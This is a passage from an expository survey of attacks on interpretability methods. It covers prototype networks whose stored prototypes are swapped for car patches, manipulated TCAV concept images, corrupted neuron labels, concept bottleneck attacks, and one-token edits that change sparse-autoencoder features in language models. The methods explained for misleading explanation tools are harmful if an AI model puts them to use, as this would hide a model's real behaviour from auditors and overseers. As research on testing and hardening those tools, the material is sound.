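This could happen without anyone intending harm. A hospital might collect scans of one disease from a clinic that compresses its files and healthy scans from a clinic that does not. The failure is also harder to spot than a head matched to a stomach. With the compressed photographs, the software shows a patch of bird beside a similar patch of the same species. Each picture shows the input accurately, but a user who sees them together naturally attributes the score to the plumage instead of the compression.

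Hoffmann and colleagues partly fixed the problem by compressing a random half of the images from every species during training. Accuracy on the two kinds of test image then differed by less than two percentage points, and the scores behaved much less erratically. This approach works when developers know which irrelevant difference to remove. The researchers suspect that other kinds of noise, such as those in medical scanners, would cause the same problem.

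### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars* (March 2025), Baniecki and Biecek replaced the stored prototypes, which both of those experiments had left unchanged. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, to recognise the same 200 bird species. For each stored prototype, they searched a collection of car photographs for the patch with the most similar representation and stored that patch's representation instead. They then retrained the final layer, which turns similarity scores into a species prediction.

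The table gives accuracy on bird photographs. The middle column is for networks that used car photographs at the projection step of normal training, without the search for close substitutes.

| Transformer behind ProtoViT | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes from training | Car prototypes from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
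| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% |

In the best case, the network lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy while its explanations matched every bird to parts of cars. The DeiT-Small version identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by matching its eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches paired blue feathers with blue paint.

The loss is probably small because the final layer uses the prototypes only as reference points. Similarities to 2,000 stored vectors can locate a bird patch in feature space, much as distances to a few landmarks fix a position on a map, whatever the landmarks are. The calculation doesn't use the pictures attached to those vectors.

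This has obvious limits as a covert attack, since the attacker needs full access to the model and anyone shown the complete prototype photographs would see cars. Baniecki and Biecek reply that small crops can hide the swap, because people tend to look for a resemblance and find one, as with a black wing beside a black car door. The result matters more as a test of the common inference that a prototype network with good accuracy has sound prototypes. Here accuracy stayed high even though the prototypes were meaningless for the task.

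Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They think prototypes can be useful for questioning a model, but that calling the model interpretable by design gives a false sense of security, and that it deserves no more trust in high-stakes decisions than an ordinary network. The substitution supports the point about trust well. It supports the claim that these networks are uninterpretable less directly, since untampered prototypes do at least come from photographs of the right species.

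### Later designs and checks on location

Some later networks are designed to bring representation and appearance closer together. PIP-Net first trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image, so that patches which look alike get similar representations. It also has no projection step, which protects it from the car substitution. However, its training uses ordinary alterations and includes no direct defense against a search for the worst possible change. Its developers also intended it to abstain on unfamiliar images, but Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this with versions trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. On average, these versions treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar, and they never abstained.

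The box on the photograph may also mark the wrong place. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) blacked out up to 2% of the pixels, starting with those that the standard display ranks highest. In ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the similarity score kept 95% of its value on average. Blacking out random pixels left 98%, so the display was hardly better than chance. Blacking out pixels chosen by a method that traces the score back through the network left only 65%. The standard display also made the network look biased, because it put 51.9% of ProtoTree's test patches almost entirely on the background, compared with 0.5% for the tracing method.

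The score for one patch can also depend on pixels far outside its box, because each late-layer unit depends on a large part of the image. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by changing only the pixels outside the box to try to lower the score inside it. If the score falls or the box moves, the box misled the user about what mattered. Of the four designs tested, ProtoPNet did worst on most measures and TesNet, which compares directions instead of distances, did best. All four improved when training penalised any difference between the scores for the full image and those for the boxed part alone.

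These checks can correct a misleading box, but they don't test the assumption that matched patches resemble each other. Hoffmann and colleagues put their noise on the patches whose scores they wanted to change, so a network could pass the spatial test and still match a head to a stomach. Xu-Darme and colleagues also warn that a network that relies on the part of the image showing the bird may still be using information that no person would understand.

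### Guarantees about the representation

Even an honest list of matches may be too short to account for the decision. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show this with an invented network that separates emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. For one image, the prototypes' similarity scores are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, and the final layer computes

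$$\text{emperor} = 10(1) + 10(3) + 7(1) = 47, \qquad \text{royal} = 5(1) + 10(8) + 15(2) = 115$$

The usual explanation would show the strongest match, a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8. A second image with scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 has the same strongest match and so would get the same explanation, but its totals of 137 for emperor and 115 for royal give the opposite answer.

Their proposal, from November 2025, is to keep adding matches until the answer can no longer change. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ of the class $c$ must satisfy

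$$\text{for every image } x: \quad \varphi(x) \text{ satisfies } \mathcal{E} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = c$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the representation that the network compares with its prototypes. The method limits the unlisted scores by geometry. If a patch lies at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype lies at distance 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. The software assumes the least favourable values within such limits and stops when class $c$ still wins.

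Such explanations can be very long. For the bird photographs, the simplest version needed 239 prototypes on average, while ProtoPNet usually shows about ten. The version based on distances listed 671 pairs of patches and prototypes for correct predictions and 98,000, which is every possible pair, for incorrect ones. Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long explanation could signal an error. This might not work for a good feature adversary, because its representation resembles that of an ordinary image of the wrong class.

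*Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to several later designs. PIP-Net needed the fewest prototypes, but its averages of 18 to 103, depending on the dataset, are a lot for a person to check even at the low end. ProtoPNet needed 99 to 314.

The guarantee covers every image whose representation meets the listed conditions, whatever the image looks like. If the altered car and Max had exactly the same representation in such a network, the same guaranteed explanation would hold for both. The proof shows that no prototype left out of the explanation could have changed the answer, but a guaranteed explanation can still include a head prototype matched to a stomach.

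## Tests on concept and neuron explanations in image models

Prototype networks show users pictures, so a user may notice when the network matches a bird's head to its stomach. Concept explanations use words such as "striped" or "bird head", which hide what the network responded to. These words depend on both the image being explained and the example images used to define them, and researchers have attacked both.

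### How TCAV computes a score

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is the name of the zebra test that Kim and colleagues built on concept vectors. The linear classifier that separates striped photographs from random ones (the comparison set) at layer $k$ gives the concept vector $v$, which has length 1 and points towards the striped side. Each zebra photograph $x$ then has a sensitivity,

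$$S(x) = \nabla h(\varphi_k(x)) \cdot v$$

where $h$ gives the network's zebra score as a function of the activations at layer $k$. If $S(x)$ is positive, a small move in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this holds:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

A score near 1 means that moving towards stripes almost always favours "zebra", and a score of 0.5 means no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues' check recomputes the score with different comparison sets, and a concept passes only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

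Suppose a layer has only two units and the analyst has four zebra photographs. The table shows the score calculation for two concept vectors that are 16 degrees apart.

| Gradient for the photograph | Sensitivity, $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ | Sensitivity, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (1, −1.2) | 0.08 | −0.36 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

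The score depends only on the signs, so a modest turn of the vector reverses the conclusion. It measures how the network's answer would change if the activations moved in a certain direction, not whether any of the photographs contains stripes.

### Concept scores for altered images

In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Kim and colleagues checked whether label adversaries fool TCAV. They used a single gradient step to make a network classify random noise and imperceptibly altered photographs of other things as zebras. The attack succeeded on 100% of the noise images and 99% of the photographs, but the distribution of concept scores still differed from that of real zebras. They suggested recording the usual scores for each class and raising an alert when the scores for a suspicious set of images differ from them, though they acknowledged that this might not be enough for a defence.

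A label adversary can leave this kind of trace because it only has to raise the score of one class. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues examined how such attacks change the activations of five ImageNet networks, using 42,000 altered images. They broke the change at a late layer into separate directions. Some were similar for every attack aimed at the same class, whatever the original picture showed, and moving the activations along one or two of them was often enough to change the label. So an attack can succeed without reproducing all the activations that a real picture of the target class would produce. In an example from *HINT* (2022), a lion photograph was altered to pass as a bird, but a classifier trained to find "mammal" in the activations still highlighted most of the lion's face.

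A feature adversary could remove the trace of an attack from TCAV scores. In the formula, the sensitivity depends on a picture only through $\varphi_k(x)$, so if someone matched each of 100 car photographs exactly to a different zebra photograph at layer $k$, the cars and the zebras would have the same TCAV score for every concept. With close matches, the scores could still differ, because a sensitivity near zero can easily change sign. Kim and colleagues tested only a one-step label attack, so their result does not show that TCAV scores would reveal a feature adversary.

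Computing the scores at earlier layers might expose the cars, since those layers would still respond to them as cars. But concept scores vary between layers even for ordinary photographs. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports this variation for zebras in GoogLeNet. The score for "striped" averaged 0.78 across layers (standard deviation 0.19), and the score for "dotted" averaged 0.46 (standard deviation 0.22). An analyst would need to know the normal pattern for each concept and layer before treating a conflict between layers as a warning.

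### Attacks on the concept images

An attacker can also leave the zebras alone and alter the photographs that define "striped". Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, did this with a version of the feature-adversary search. For each concept image $x_i$ they looked for the change

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\varphi_k(x_i + \delta) - \mu\|$$

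with $\epsilon$ set to 8 out of 255. Here $\mu$ is an average representation, which takes the place of the guide image. To hide a concept, they averaged over 1,000 random photographs. To make an irrelevant concept look important, they averaged over images of a relevant one.

Their main test used InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet), 40 striped images and 70 comparison sets of 50 photographs each. They reported the average sensitivity instead of the share of positive sensitivities. The last column of the table gives the range over seven versions of the attack, each aimed at a different layer.

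| Layer | Original striped images | With plain random noise | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17–0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29–0.40 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19–0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18–0.44 |

The attack lowered the score considerably at every layer, even when it targeted a different layer from the one the analyst examined. In a direct comparison of concepts, "dotted" became more important to "zebra" than "striped" was. The attack could also make a concept appear more important. After the researchers moved photographs of corgis towards a honeycomb texture, "corgi" appeared to matter to the class "honeycomb". Striped images altered for InceptionV1 also lowered the scores in MobileNetV2 and in all but one of the tested blocks of a vision transformer.

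Brown and Kvinge conclude from the noise column that these methods are brittle even without an attacker. The mixed3b result supports this, since noise lowered the score by almost a third, but at mixed4a and mixed4b the change was no larger than the stated uncertainty.

This attack changes neither the network nor the zebra photographs, so if stripes mattered to the network before, they still do, and the new score is unfaithful. The explanation of the altered car had the opposite problem, since it was faithful but inaccurate about the photograph. This attack can also distort more explanations, because analysts may reuse the same concept images for many classes and models.

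Kim and colleagues' significance test offers little protection against the attack, because it varies the comparison photographs but keeps the same concept images. The attack's effect persisted across all 70 comparison sets. Their other check, synthesising a picture that strongly activates the concept vector, also helps little, because the pictures for the attacked vectors had strange colours but still looked striped, scaly or honeycombed.

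### Combining layers as a defence

He and colleagues developed GCAV mainly to make concept scores agree across layers. It compresses the concept vectors from all layers to a common size, trains a network to align them, merges them into one vector, and maps that vector back to each layer. Because GCAV uses every layer, they expected it to be harder to mislead by attacking a single layer.

In one test, researchers used Brown and Kvinge's attack on GoogLeNet to alter the "dotted" images so that their activations at one late layer, mixed5a, moved towards those of "striped" images. They then computed the scores for "zebra".

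| Method | At mixed5a | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.52 → 0.96 (+84.61%) | 0.46 → 0.75 (+61.77%) |
| With the combined vector | 0.38 → 0.49 (+28.49%) | 0.37 → 0.53 (+42.63%) |

Combining layers helped most at the layer under attack. The average still rose by 42.63%, so the combined vector carried over much of the attack's effect at other layers. The test covered only one concept, one class and one network, and the attacker did not try to mislead the combined vector itself. An attacker who knew about the defence could target several layers at once.

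Part of GCAV's training penalises differences between the scores at different layers, so agreement between them is no longer independent evidence that the score is right. The penalty might also remove conflicts between early and late layers, which are one of the few signs of a feature adversary.

### Dependence on the comparison images

The comparison images usually get less attention than the concept images, although they affect the result just as directly. This is easiest to see in a simple version of the method, described in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), which replaces the classifier with a subtraction:

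$$v = \text{average of concept activations} - \text{average of comparison activations}$$

Suppose the striped images average (3, 2) at a layer with two units. If the comparison images average (1, 2), the vector is (2, 0). If they average (3, 0), it is (0, 2), perpendicular to the first. For a zebra photograph with gradient (1, −1), the sensitivity is 2 with the first vector and −2 with the second, even though the striped images are the same. An analyst who compared striped animals outdoors with random indoor scenes might get a vector that partly represents grass.

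In *Concept Activation Vectors* (September 2025), Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues analysed this dependence and described the choice of comparison images as rather arbitrary. To illustrate the worst case, they manipulated the concept vector in a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 and could push the sensitivities of three classes towards positive or negative values at will. Their attack works on activations, so it shows how far the scores could move in principle, but an attacker would still have to find real comparison photographs that produce such a vector.

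The random choice of comparison examples can greatly change what a concept vector retrieves. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Adversarial TCAV* (2020), Soni, Shah and colleagues fitted a vector for "tail" in the network VGG16 and used it to retrieve cat photographs. Over 50 random draws of the comparison examples, the share of cats retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%. They narrowed the range to 62% to 90% by altering both sets of examples to separate them more clearly and averaging several vectors. However, their comparison examples were random arrays of numbers, and random photographs might cause less variation.

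More comparison images make the vector itself steadier, but they don't always steady the score. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that when a concept has no real influence on a class, the sensitivities lie close to zero, and even tiny changes in the vector flip their signs. They replace each yes-or-no vote with

$$\Phi(\alpha S(x))$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha = 1$, the two scores in the four-zebra example become 0.60 and 0.54 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. This makes accidental reversals less likely. It cannot correct a vector that an attacker has turned towards a different concept.

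### Labels for individual neurons

Another approach labels each unit by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested whether such labels also hold for images altered to change the network's predicted class. They made ten altered versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, one for each of the ten classes the networks considered least likely. For every unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, they compared the 1% of ordinary images that activated it most with the 1% of altered images that activated it most.

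In VGG-16, unit 147 appeared to detect bird heads, because the ordinary photographs that activated it most showed them. Among the altered images, it responded to a variety of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds, but it did not respond to altered photographs of birds. In general, the more specific a unit seemed on ordinary photographs, the more its response to altered images followed the class the attacker had chosen rather than the images' visible content.

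Dong and colleagues conclude that these units don't truly detect objects or parts, only "recurrent discriminative patches" that go with a certain output. Their evidence shows that the label "bird head" can't be relied on to describe what is in an arbitrary picture. Whether the unit is a bird-head detector that an attacker can fool, or never was one, depends partly on what counts as detecting. Either way, activity in unit 147 still seems to be good evidence that the network favours the output "bird", so the label may describe the unit's role in the decision better than it describes the picture.

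The altered images were also unusual as a group. Given one altered and one ordinary image, a statistical model of each class's ordinary representations would rank the altered one as more unusual 82% to 93% of the time, depending on the network. A feature adversary matched to a real bird photograph would be a harder test.

Dong and colleagues then retrained the networks to represent an image and its altered copy similarly. Afterwards, units responded much more consistently to visible content, but accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

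Neuron labels also depend on the images used to assign them. Network Dissection, a widely used labelling method, finds the regions of many "probing" images where a unit is most active and labels the unit with the concept whose hand-drawn outlines best overlap those regions. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, attacked this method and MILAN, which instead writes a short description of each unit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, changed the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers of a network trained to recognise scenes. Carefully designed changes to fewer than 10% of the probing images changed the labels of more than 80% of units. In one example, a unit's label changed from "buses" to "beds".

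A changed label may still be close to the original, especially after random noise, which may just swap two similar concepts. MILAN's descriptions before and after this noise had an average similarity of 0.83 out of 1 in the deepest layer tested. The designed changes are more worrying because the attacker can choose the new concept. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks for units that respond to skin colour, using probing images supplied by the company under audit. The company could alter the images invisibly and leave the biased network unchanged.

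### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes concepts part of the decision. One part of the network, $g$, turns the image into a score for each concept on a fixed list, and another part, $f$, uses only those scores to choose the class:

$$\text{class}(x) = f(g(x))$$

A bird classifier might first predict features such as a black wing and a long bill, then use them to predict the species. TCAV requires fitting a concept vector after training, but this classifier doesn't, because its training data include labels for the concepts.

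Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, tried to change the concepts a model reported without changing the class it predicted. They used 500 test images from each dataset, including bird photographs with 112 concepts and knee X-rays with 10 medical ones. The table shows how often they erased a reported concept for the birds, or changed a medical value by more than a set amount for the X-rays. The model learns concepts and classes together in joint training, and learns the concepts first in sequential training.

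| Model and attack | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, ordinary label attack | 1% | 0% |
| Joint training, concept attack | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential training, concept attack | 56% | 54% |
| Robust training, concept attack | 23% | 1% |

When an attack erased and added bird concepts at the same time, the concept lists from before and after the attack shared only about 20% of their combined entries. The effect of an ordinary label attack is less clear than the first row suggests, because in another test it left only 77% of a bird's original concepts in place.

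The class depends only on the concepts, yet the concepts can change a lot while the class stays the same. Part of the reason is probably that the model lists a bird concept as present if its score is at least 0.5. Lowering a score from 0.55 to 0.45 removes the concept from the list but hardly affects the class calculation. This can't explain the X-ray results, where a concept's value had to change by more than 2 to count. There, the concept must have had little weight in the class calculation, or changes in other concepts must have compensated.

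*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) presents the opposite attack, a search for images that look the same and produce the same list of concepts but receive a different class. In a strict bottleneck, the attack must change the concept scores enough to alter the class but not the list. A user who sees only the list would find no reason for the new class.

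Baniecki and Biecek consider concept bottleneck models harder to manipulate than prototype networks. An attacker can't replace the concepts with unrelated ones, such as car parts, without being noticed, because training ties each concept to a human label and users can compare the named concept with the picture. This comparison is useful for a concept like a black wing, but less so for X-rays. Sinha and colleagues raised a model's score for bone spurs in a knee X-ray without changing its overall grade for the disease. A patient couldn't check that score, and a doctor who trusted it might prescribe treatment for a problem the patient doesn't have.

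## Tests on sparse autoencoder features in language models

Unlike concept vectors and concept bottleneck models, SAEs don't need a list of concepts chosen in advance. Researchers use them mostly on language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The smallest change an attacker can make to the text is one token, which a careful reader can see, whereas a change to an image can be spread invisibly over thousands of pixels.

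### From activations to labelled units

For each token, a language model produces a list of activations $h$ at every layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one layer uses the weights $W_e$ to turn $h$ into a sparse list $z$, and the weights $W_d$ to turn $z$ into $\hat{h}$, a reconstruction of $h$. Each row of $W_e$ computes one unit's score as a weighted sum of the activations, and a non-linear step then sets most of the scores to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the positive scores among the $k$ highest, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps each score that exceeds its unit's learned threshold. Each column of $W_d$ is one unit's direction in activation space, and $\hat{h}$ is the sum of the active units' directions, weighted by $z$, plus a constant. Training reduces the error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ while keeping the number of active units small, and doesn't use the meaning of the text.

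A language model usually writes the labels, and another model then checks how well each label predicts which passages activate the unit. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that this process has little human oversight. They also distinguish failures of the SAE, which may split one concept between two units with no sensible boundary, from failures of the labelling model, which may overlook a pattern such as a shared word ending. Even a good label describes ordinary passages, so it has the same weakness as the label "bird head" had for units in image models.

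Li and colleagues compare the units for two texts by listing the $k$ most active ones for each and counting how many appear on both lists:

$$\text{overlap}(z, z') = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

Here $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active units. The table shows an invented SAE with five units and $k = 3$.

| Unit | Score for the original headline | Score for the altered headline |
|---|---|---|
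| Business | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Companies | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Months | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Warfare | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Athletics | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The top three change from "business", "companies" and "months" to "business", "companies" and "warfare". Two of the three are the same, so the overlap is 67%, even though no score moves by more than 0.1. The measure ignores how strongly each unit is active, so losing "months" counts as much as losing "business" would.

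### Changing one token

In May 2025, Li and colleagues used this measure to test SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3 8B. The texts came from four datasets: harmful requests, news headlines, sentences from film reviews, and sentences about art and science. For each setting they took 200 pairs of unrelated texts. They replaced one token of the first text, or added one at the end, to make its active units either more like those of the second text or less like they were before the change.

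Changing a single token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. In one case, changing "sales" to "defenses" in the business headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a headline about the runner El Guerrouj from 27.1% to 61.3%.

When the aim was only to move away from the original, the overlap with it fell to roughly 20% to 30%. Replacing "Depot" with the programming term "UITableView" in "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" reduced the overlap to 23.8%. Unrelated texts in the paper's examples overlapped by 27% to 29% before any changes, so by this measure the altered headline is about as similar to its original as an unrelated text would be.

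Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual units on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the units they selected, and with about 90% when switching units off. In "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut", changing "bounce" to "estate" moved one unit from 9,715th place to 9th. Some of the least active units never responded, probably because nothing activates them.

These edits change the headline's meaning, so a unit for sales should switch off when the headline is about declining defenses. But the units that switch on should then relate to defenses, which makes a 61% overlap with a story about a runner hard to explain.

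Another example avoids the objection. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE units, lists one that responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a stabbed man who hurled a radio against a post, Li and colleagues changed "several times" to "Mesozoic times". The unit stopped activating at "hurled", which was still in the sentence, so anyone relying on the unit would have concluded that the sentence contained no such verb.

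### Whether the language model changed too

Li and colleagues argue that the language model hardly changed. If so, the changed units are unfaithful to the model, unlike the explanation of the altered car. Their main evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that read one broad concept from the model's activations. The probe for headlines detected business stories, and the others detected harmful requests, positive sentiment, and art or the humanities. Each was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share of cases missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by no more than 1.8 for headlines. The researchers also read the model's summaries of the texts, which rarely reflected the inserted token.

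A linear probe answers yes when

$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

so it responds to movement in only one direction, $w$. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, which leaves 4,095 perpendicular directions in which $h$ could move any distance without affecting the probe. Even movement along $w$ has no effect on the count of missed cases unless it crosses the boundary. If someone had tested Caffenet with a probe for "taken outdoors", the probe might have given the same answer for the car before and after the alteration, although the representation had moved almost all the way to a dog's.

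The activations must in fact have moved, because $z$ depends on nothing else. How far is less certain. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) assumes that a trained SAE's output never changes faster than some rate $L$, which would give a minimum for the movement:

$$\|h - h'\| \ge \frac{\|\hat{h} - \hat{h}'\|}{L}$$

The assumption suits an SAE that uses ReLU, but TopK and JumpReLU make units switch on and off abruptly, so a small movement can swap several units. A tiny movement seems less likely to explain a unit's rise from 9,715th place to 9th.

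The probes do support the narrower conclusion that the altered texts were probably not feature adversaries in the full sense. If the altered business headline's activations had been as close to the sports headline's as the altered car's were to Max's, the business probe should usually have classified the headline as not business, but it rarely did. An SAE that lists mostly the same units for both headlines therefore overstates their similarity inside the model. Claiming that the model's activations barely changed would require a direct measurement, such as the distance ratio that Sabour and colleagues used.

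### What a synonym does

As a control, Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. None of the selected units switched on or off.

An ordinary edit that keeps the meaning already causes between a third and a half of the drop in overlap caused by the adversarial edit, so the fair baseline is about 70%, not 100%. This makes the adversarial drop look less dramatic but the result for unrelated texts look worse. Li and colleagues note that their best overlap with an unrelated text was only about 15 percentage points below the overlap between a text and its own synonym version.

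In the control, by contrast, no synonym switched off any of the individual units tested, which were among the most active for their texts. The 90% success rate therefore describes what a deliberate attacker can do, and a user who faces no attacker can trust the few most active units more than the full list.

A synonym is also a less disruptive edit than "UITableView" in the middle of a headline. Some of the adversarial effect could come from inserting anything strange, so a random, equally odd token would be a better control. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) show how much the size of an edit can matter in models of brain signals. Removing one frequency band changed their SAEs' units 7.33 times as much as removing a control band. When they adjusted the two edits to distort the signal equally, the ratio fell to 1.42. They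 did not test language models, where it is less obvious how to measure the size of an edit.

### Units that disappear under a paraphrase

The invented example suggests why synonyms change the list but not its strongest members. "Months" was active by a margin of only 0.1, so a slight change let "warfare" displace it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found this pattern in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. When a text was paraphrased, 94.1% of the active units closest to the cutoff became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

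Units active on only 0.5% to 5% of texts were the least stable under paraphrase. On average, they stayed active after a paraphrase 64.5% of the time with 32 active units allowed, 59.1% with 64 and 49.7% with 128. Allowing more active units made the reconstruction of $h$ more accurate but also put more scores close to the cutoff. A developer who chose an SAE by reconstruction error alone would therefore tend to pick one with less reliable rare units.

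Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty that applied when a unit just below the cutoff outranked one that was active on the original text. On new texts, this raised the survival of rare units from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The gain was small on Qwen2.5, where survival was already above 90%, and there was no gain on Gemma 2. They tested only paraphrases, so it is unclear whether the penalty would hinder an attacker.

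Competition for a fixed number of active slots can't fully explain the synonym result, because the Gemma SAEs that Li and colleagues tested give each unit its own threshold. However, the overlap measure counts only the top $k$ units, so a weakly active unit can still drop off the list when another unit's score rises.

A unit can also fail to respond to text that plainly fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling the ones that activate a unit, then counted how often the unit responded. Their sample from a Gemma 2 SAE with about a million units included 1,347 that were easy to interpret. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the unit's real examples, against 83%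 for real examples, so the misses were not due to poor passages.

Most of the interpretable units did well, but the sample excluded rare units and those that needed a long context, so the true miss rate may be higher. An inactive unit is weak evidence that its concept is absent, even when nobody has tampered with the text.

Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs, those with more units, responded less reliably on average. Huang and colleagues saw almost no effect of width in GPT-2, but their largest GPT-2 SAE had only 12,288 units. In Gemma 2, quadrupling the width to 65,536 units slightly lowered the survival of rare units, from 67.2% to 64.7%, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding.

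### Units that depend on the training run

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and a different start can produce different units. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. They counted a unit as reappearing if another SAE had one with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most units reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

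Removing unstable units did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions than removing stable units, even though four times as many unstable units were removed. The labels for unstable units also tended to describe the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable units.

Individual unstable units rarely reappeared across runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. A flat surface can be described equally well by axes running north and east or north-east and north-west, and the directions the SAEs learned seem similarly arbitrary. Such a unit reflects something real in the model, but its direction, and hence its label, depends partly on the training run. Two analysts using SAEs from different runs could therefore explain the same headline differently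 without either making a mistake.

Stability also depends on the number of active units. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of units were stable with 64 active units, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Given one stable and one unstable unit, statistics from a single run ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, so an analyst could set aside doubtful units without training dozens of SAEs.

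### Finding what caused a unit to activate

A list of passages that activate a unit shows only what tends to be present when it is active. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested units by changing the text. They picked the 100 units in each SAE whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text, then inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each unit into ordinary web text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the units, including those with small effects. In the main results, the effect was large for 23% to 66%.

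A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 units that didn't respond to inserted tokens. Some were passages without reasoning that activated the unit, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate it. All the units failed this test, and many had evidently responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks", which often accompany reasoning but can appear without it.

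The standard was strict because a handful of counterexamples was enough to reject a unit, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a determined critic can always find some. Ma and colleagues also allow that a model may spread reasoning across many units. Their result is evidence against labelling a single unit "reasoning" based on its top examples, but it doesn't show that the models fail to reason.

Tracing works in the other direction, from an active unit back to the input. For an active unit $i$ in a ReLU SAE, the chain rule gives its sensitivity to the vector $e_t$ that represents token $t$:

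$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial e_t} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_t}\right)^{\top} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the unit's row of $W_e$. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) uses this route to pass the importance of SAE units back to the tokens of a language model's input.

The best test of whether tracing finds the real cause comes from images. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied SAEs trained on a CLIP vision transformer, whose layers mix information from the whole picture. One unit, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but tracing pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. When the researchers rebuilt images patch by patch on a blank background, the traced patches restored a unit's activation better than the patches where it had been most active. At layer 22,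 the location of the activation was misleading for about 14% of the 100 units they inspected.

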